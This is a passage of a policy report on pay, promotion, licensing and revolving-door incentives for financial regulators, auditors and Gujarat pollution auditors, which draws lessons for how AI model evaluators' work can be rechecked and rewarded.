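Kalmenovitz's 2019 draft of *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* covers 1,914 SEC enforcement attorneys and 3,178 civil actions from 2002 to 2017. The attorneys normally move up one grade at a time within the same office, so Kalmenovitz could estimate how much each would gain from the next promotion. This promotion incentive averaged 23 per cent, compared with 349 per cent in research on company chief executives.

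According to *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (LeBow College of Business, 2022), attorneys who had filed a case had a 58.1 per cent chance of promotion, compared with 46.4 per cent for those who had not. Other differences between the two groups presumably explain most of that gap, since the estimated effect of taking part in at least one action was only 1.6 to 2.1 per cent.

Attorneys who stood to gain more from promotion did more enforcement. Those at the 90th percentile of this incentive were 11 percentage points more likely to bring an enforcement action than those at the 10th, a difference equal to 16 per cent of the average. The effect held when Kalmenovitz compared attorneys in the same office and grade in the same year.

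But attorneys with different salaries may also differ in experience or ability. Kalmenovitz therefore used the SEC's move to a new pay system in 2002, when it rounded each salary up to the nearest step on the new scale. Suppose the steps were $100,000 and $103,000, and the next grade paid $120,000. An attorney on $99,900 would move to $100,000 and could expect a 20 per cent rise on promotion. A colleague on $100,100 would move to $103,000 and could expect only 16.5 per cent. They had earned almost the same before the change, so a later difference in their enforcement work probably comes from their different incentives. In this smaller group too, stronger incentives led to more enforcement.

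The attorneys with stronger incentives brought more cases with several defendants, alleged fraud or a parallel criminal prosecution, and were involved in tougher settlements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests a risk that they would file easy cases instead, but perhaps their supervisors could tell an important case from a routine one. However, attorneys also have to decide not to sue innocent firms, and a count of lawsuits doesn't include those decisions.

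Ambitious attorneys may also have taken cases that their colleagues would otherwise have handled, which wouldn't increase enforcement overall. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because offices with larger pay gaps between grades filed more cases in total.

All of these attorneys already worked at the SEC, so the study measures how promotion prospects affect effort. It doesn't show whether better prospects would attract stronger applicants or keep stronger staff. In POGO's *Retiring SEC Lawyer Revolving Door Causes Weak Enforcement*, James Kidney, a retiring SEC lawyer, complained of losing "our best and brightest as they see no place to go in the agency". He blamed managers who were building credentials for jobs in industry. His is only one account, but it suggests that promotion prospects affect retention as well as effort.

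Promotion incentives would be harder to design for bank examiners, who don't file lawsuits. The Cato Institute's *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* supports incentive pay, arguing that bank executives have strong incentives to put shareholders first, so regulators need strong incentives to restrain them. But bank failures, like serious flaws in AI systems, are so rare and slow to appear that a clean record is weak evidence of an examiner's skill.

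### What a cooling-off rule costs

The American cooling-off rule applies to senior federal employees whose base pay is at least $172,400. For a year after leaving, they can't contact their former agency on behalf of anyone else, or represent or advise foreign entities. They can still take a job in the industry immediately and advise colleagues behind the scenes, so the rule costs them much less than a year's salary.

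Someone just below the threshold escapes these restrictions. If staff didn't care about later jobs, about as many should earn slightly less than the threshold as slightly more. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined almost 22 million yearly records of federal employees from 2004 to 2021, and found unusual clusters of staff earning just below the threshold at 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the main regulators of national banks and bank deposits. The 33 agencies tended to be more independent and to oversee higher-paying industries.

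The researchers express the employee's decision as

Δ*w*/*w* = *λθτ*/(*r* − *μ*)

where *w* is the threshold salary and Δ*w* is the most she would give up each year to stay below it. The chance of an outside offer is *λ*, the attraction of industry relative to government is *θ*, and *τ* is the share of her industry earnings that the restrictions would cost her. Dividing by *r* − *μ*, the interest rate minus the growth rate of her earnings, turns the yearly loss into a lifetime one. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance of an offer each year, industry is 1.5 times as attractive, the restrictions would cost her 1.5 per cent of her earnings there, and *r* − *μ* is 3 per cent. She would then give up 3.75 per cent of $172,400, or about $6,500 a year.

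At the 33 agencies, the employees most willing to stay below the threshold would give up an estimated $6,400 a year. About half of the staff who would otherwise have earned just above the threshold kept their pay below it. Only 4.3 per cent of staff at these agencies ever earned within the $5,000 just below the threshold, so this doesn't mean that half of all regulators were planning to leave.

The rule's main drawback may be its effect on promotions. As people approached the threshold, they received fewer promotions and smaller pay rises, although their chance of a performance bonus didn't change. Yet over their careers, they had received nearly 30 per cent more promotions and 22 per cent higher bonuses than other employees in a broad range around the threshold. So the rule gives some of the strongest staff a reason to turn down senior posts. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found a similar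 effect from a law that uses a salary threshold for congressional staff.

The SEC provides a useful test because its staff were exempt from the rule until April 2014. Their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC attorneys above the threshold also increased their enforcement work once the rule applied to them, which suggests that the prospect of an industry job had made some of them more lenient.

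That result seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues' finding about aggressive trial lawyers. It is better evidence of cause than theirs, because the change in job prospects came from a new rule rather than from the lawyers' own choices. But both findings could be true, since a lawyer might build her reputation with a few difficult lawsuits while passing over other cases that would annoy potential employers.

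Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate changes to the restrictions. Extending them to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of labour to the government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing them would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. Another version of the study, summarised in LeBow College of Business' *Closing the Revolving Door*, puts the effects of abolition at almost 3 per cent for leniency and 0.07 per cent for labour supply.

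The rule therefore reduces recruitment very little in either version, but its benefit is also small, partly because staff can avoid the rule by keeping their salaries down. The figures also measure how many people would work for the government, not their ability. If the rule put off the candidates with the best prospects in industry, the loss would be more serious than the percentages suggest.

A stricter rule could have a much larger effect, because the American rule still lets former regulators take paid jobs in industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues for basing restrictions on the agency a person left and their new role. This makes sense because agencies differ so much. Staff at 133 of the 166 showed no clear sign of responding to the threshold.

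### Examiners who work inside banks

A regulator can become too sympathetic to an industry even without hoping for a job there. American bank regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some examiners have worked from the banks' offices. They learn how a complicated bank operates and can ask questions as soon as something looks wrong. But an examiner may spend more time with the bank's staff than with her colleagues at the agency, and come to accept the staff's view of which risks are normal. AI evaluators who work inside companies face the same danger.

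Regulators move examiners to a different bank after a few years to keep them from becoming loyal to the bank they oversee. Research on the SEC gives some indirect support for the idea that loyalties change with surroundings. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a 2026 study of the SEC's reviews of company filings. Reviewers who came from industry identified less with their old profession the longer they worked at the SEC. Similarly, an examiner who stayed in a bank's offices for too long could come to identify with the bank.

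Moving examiners between banks also loses some of what they have learned, and each newcomer needs time to understand the company, as an AI evaluator on a short pilot does. The regulator can reduce this loss by staggering the moves so that someone on each team already knows the bank.

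## Auditors of company accounts and of factory pollution

Bank examiners work for the government, but most auditors work for private firms. The company under audit usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Researchers have studied how pay and entry rules affect the people who audit company accounts in the United States. In India, economists tested whether pollution auditors report more honestly when someone else repeats their measurements.

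### Audit salaries and corrected accounts

A company that finds a serious error in its published accounts issues a corrected version, called a restatement. The auditors should have caught the error, so restatements are a rough measure of audit quality. Hoopes, Merkley, Pacelli and Schroeder (2018) compared American offices of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, from 2004 to 2013. Offices that paid their audit staff less had a larger share of clients with restatements.

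The researchers took the salaries from firms' visa applications for foreign staff. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, the visa programme bars firms from offering foreign recruits less than American graduates, so the researchers treat the figures as a reasonable guide to what each office pays all its new staff. But the rule sets only a minimum, so an office could pay a foreign specialist more than her colleagues.

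The link between pay and restatements may not be causal. Offices in rich cities probably pay more, and their clients may keep better books. A well-run office may both pay and train its staff better. Offices with higher salaries also charged higher fees, so the companies that care most about accuracy may have chosen them. Even if higher pay does improve audits, the study can't show whether it attracts better recruits or makes staff work harder.

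Hoopes and colleagues also found lower audit quality where audit staff earned less relative to staff in the firm's other businesses. The Roy model predicts this, because a good recruit can move to consulting without changing employer. *Labor Market Concentration and Audit Quality* (2020) quotes a 2015 speech by Steven Harris, a board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American audit firms. Harris had heard that some students were questioning their decision to study accounting because the firms' consulting arms paid more. Anthropic's alignment researchers have a similar option to move to pretraining within the company.

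The form of pay may matter as well as the amount. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2024), in *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality*, used confidential pay records to study the accountants who prepare companies' books. Going Concern's *Researchers Shockingly Discover That If You Pay Low Level Grunts More* reports that better-paid accountants did better financial reporting, but that bonuses tied to the company's performance may encourage them to ignore questionable entries. Armstrong attributes the better reporting to well-paid accountants having more to lose by overlooking an error. If so, higher pay should improve the conduct of existing staff even if it doesn't attract better applicants.

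### An extra year of study

Only a certified public accountant (CPA) can legally audit an American public company. The licence used to require 120 semester hours of college courses, which usually take four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and by 2016 every other licensing jurisdiction had done the same. Supporters expected the extra year to train accountants better and attract stronger candidates. Critics of licensing, following the economist Milton Friedman, expected it mainly to protect existing accountants from competition.

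Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, tested these predictions using the different dates on which states adopted the rule. The working paper, Barrios (2021), gives the details. The number of first-time candidates for the licensing exam fell by about 15 per cent. The number who passed all four parts in one sitting fell by 10 per cent and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

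Losing the people who failed everything made little difference to the profession, since they wouldn't have got a licence at that sitting anyway, but losing those who passed everything meant fewer strong accountants. Many candidates had rushed to take the exam in the year before the rule took effect, when numbers rose by 21 per cent. That could explain a dip immediately afterwards, but numbers stayed down for at least three years.

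An extra year of required study costs the most able candidates most, because they could have earned the most by working. In the first section's worked example, an institute with a flat wage of £150,000 and a mission worth £60,000 to candidates attracts everyone with an ability of up to 2.1. If it starts to require another year of study, a candidate with ability *a* gives up a year's outside pay of £100,000 × *a*. Spread over a ten-year career, that is £10,000 × *a* a year, so she now accepts only if the wage and mission, together worth £210,000, are worth at least £110,000 × *a*. The limit falls to about 1.9, and the institute loses its best applicants even if the course is free.

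The requirement could still be worthwhile if it made the remaining accountants better. Barrios tested this with the online CVs of more than 17,000 CPAs in 11 states, comparing people of the same sex who had started work in the same year, some under the rule and some not. Both groups were promoted about as quickly, stayed at each firm about as long and left public accounting at similar rates. Their written job descriptions were equally complex.

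CVs are a crude measure of skill, and people write their own. But Barrios found that accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without, so CV data can reveal some differences. His result on who leaves public accounting is less secure. An earlier draft of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants under the rule left faster than the others.

Barrios suggests that the extra year did little because candidates could fill it with almost any courses. A second major or unrelated courses outside any degree counted as much as advanced accounting. Weak candidates could meet the requirement with easy courses, and strong candidates had better uses for the year. A registry of AI auditors that required long study could also lose able people, including those who taught themselves to break models.

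The cost of the extra year also affected who entered the profession. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) found that entry fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others. The evidence on parents' income and financial aid suggests that money was part of the reason.

American states have started to loosen the rule amid concern about a shortage of accountants. According to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*, at least half have created new routes to a licence that let experience replace some of the college credits. If Barrios is right, these states should gain candidates without losing quality. The states are again acting at different times, so researchers can test this in the same way. But easier entry won't attract many of the students who choose consulting because it pays better.

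### A pay cut at the audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms' work, which gives investors a second check on the audits of public companies. In January 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, approved a PCAOB budget 9.4 per cent smaller than the year before and cut pay by 52 per cent for the chair and 42 per cent for the other board members (SEC, 2026).

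Eight days later, the SEC (2026) announced new members for four of the five seats. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired from the Big Four firm EY in 2019 after 40 years. Two of the others, Mark Calabria and Kyle Hauptman, came from government posts. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, praised the appointees for accepting pay "much more in line with the ethos of public service".

The SEC could therefore fill the board at roughly half the old salaries, but outsiders don't know who would have taken the job at the higher pay. A retired partner may not need the money, and officials probably compare the job with other government work. The cut is most likely to deter people in mid-career at an audit firm, who would give up the most income. Because the cut applied to board members, it is not direct evidence about recruiting the inspectors who examine audits.

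The PCAOB is changing in other ways. Its chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, was due to leave in July after 17 years (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart*), though one departure reveals little about pay. The PCAOB also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Logothetis supports reassessing the inspection programme and asking whether automation and AI could improve it (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). If inspections became less thorough, auditors would have less reason to be careful, whatever they earned.

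### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how the system worked and what happened when they changed it. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

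The court that created the system had included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

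Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010, while another 240 kept the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings for the same pollutants at the same places.

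In the second year the researchers added accuracy pay. For each pollutant *p* they calculated

*d*ₚ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading)/*s*ₚ

where *s*ₚ is the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these differences for water and for air, and took the mean of the two averages as the auditor's score. A score of zero meant that the two sets of readings agreed on average. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000. Because the score counted readings that were too high against readings that were too low, honest errors tended to cancel out, while systematic under-reporting did not.

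### False reports and pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had reported most of their readings as just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

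| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

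About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution could easily have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

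The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent above it. An accurate evaluation of an AI model may similarly change little unless somebody is willing to act on it.

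Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The estimate of the benefits depends on uncertain assumptions about the harm that the pollution would have done.

### What each change contributed

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They think each change depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the numbers, or secretly take money from the plant. This is a reason to doubt that pooled funding alone would be enough for AI evaluators.

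Some separate evidence suggests that the repeat readings improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the old system later reported more accurately at such plants, probably because they had realised that a check was possible there too. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents ten readings has only an 11 per cent chance that none of them will be checked.

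Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, so the researchers could check whether reporting changed when it started. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling through the first year, perhaps because the plants were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay started, reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the money made reports more honest, but the researchers didn't randomise accuracy pay. They had also just used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy score worked, and some auditors may have responded to seeing their own results.

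The bonus was also too small to explain honest reporting by itself. The researchers estimated that travelling to a plant and taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. Moving from the lowest rate to the highest gained an auditor at most 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about profit on that one audit would therefore have made more money by inventing the readings. Fear of losing a certificate, or future work at the higher fee, probably also kept auditors honest.

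### The same firms under both systems

The improvement came mainly from audit firms changing their behavior, which this report calls an effort effect. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare a firm's reports on plants that had hired it with its reports on plants the researchers had assigned to it.

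Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms. If the new system had worked by attracting better firms, the difference within each firm should have been smaller than the overall one. The comparison with repeat readings is less clear. The difference within each firm was smaller there, at 0.15 standard deviations against 0.21 overall, but that comparison covers fewer plants, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

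A firm could still have sent its most careful teams to the plants where someone might repeat their work. The researchers tracked firms rather than individual teams, so they couldn't rule this out. Even then, the firm would only have been reassigning existing staff.

The experiment therefore can't show whether paying auditors for accuracy attracts more honest or more skilled people to the job. More firms wanted to take part than the researchers could use, which shows that the terms were attractive. But all the firms already had certificates, and the researchers assigned plants according to each firm's capacity. Someone choosing a career would also need to believe that the new terms would last more than two years.

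Gujarat later made parts of the system permanent. In January 2015 the state introduced random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. 3ie doesn't list accuracy pay among the changes.

India's national rules on environmental audits go less far. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random and can bar those who falsify data, but leaves fees to later guidelines. The rules also refer to audits that a company assigns, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

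### Which parts of an AI evaluator's work can someone repeat?

Paying auditors for accuracy was possible in Gujarat because a second person could take the same reading. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors, and pollution usually didn't change much in ten days. The colleges also took many readings, so one unusual day at a plant had little effect on an auditor's score.

Averaging rechecks makes it reasonable to link pay more strongly to performance, because it reduces *σ*², the noise in Holmström's formula for the best share, 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c*″). If a single recheck is so noisy that *rσ*²*c*″ equals 4, the best share is 20 per cent. The average of 16 independent rechecks has a sixteenth of the variance, which reduces *rσ*²*c*″ to 0.25 and raises the best share to 80 per cent.

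Some of an AI evaluator's tasks resemble a pollution reading, while others have no equivalent second measurement.

| Task | Possible recheck |
|---|---|
| Running a fixed set of tests on a model | Another evaluator runs the same tests |
| Marking the model's answers | A second person marks a sample without seeing the first marks |
| Reporting a flaw | Somebody else tries to reproduce it |
| Searching for unknown flaws and finding none | A second team searches, but may miss the same flaws |
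| Interviewing the developer's staff | Someone interviews them again, though they may change their account |
| Judging whether a model is safe enough to release | None that gives a clear answer |

Repeating a standard test should be cheaper than revisiting a factory, since it mostly takes computing time. But the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, its settings and its safeguards, or the second evaluator would be testing a different system. Results will also vary by chance. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 400 tasks, two honest evaluators could easily report success rates three or four percentage points apart, but a gap of 15 points would need another explanation.

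A search that finds nothing is harder to check than a reported flaw. A second team may find a serious flaw that the first missed, but if it also finds nothing, both teams may have been careless. Employers can learn more by planting flaws for evaluators to find, but this only tests for the kinds of flaws the employer thought of, and an evaluator's most valuable discovery may be one that nobody expected.

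Whether a model is safe enough is the hardest decision to score. If an evaluator advises against a launch and the company delays it, nobody learns what the model would have done. If the company launches the model and nothing goes wrong, the evaluator may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky. A second expert can review the evaluator's reasoning, but the two may agree only because they share the same assumptions.

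An institute that separated routine testing from open-ended investigation, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests, could therefore pay its testers for accuracy. But the people who advise on a launch would still need to know how far to trust the test results.

People who recheck audits also need access and independence. After Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its October assessment, only someone with similar access could have repeated the work. Gujarat's colleges weren't allowed to audit the plants they rechecked, so they didn't compete with the auditors for that work. AI evaluation is such a small field that the second evaluator may be the first one's rival or former colleague, or someone whose work the first will check next. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, auditors and checkers might eventually collude.
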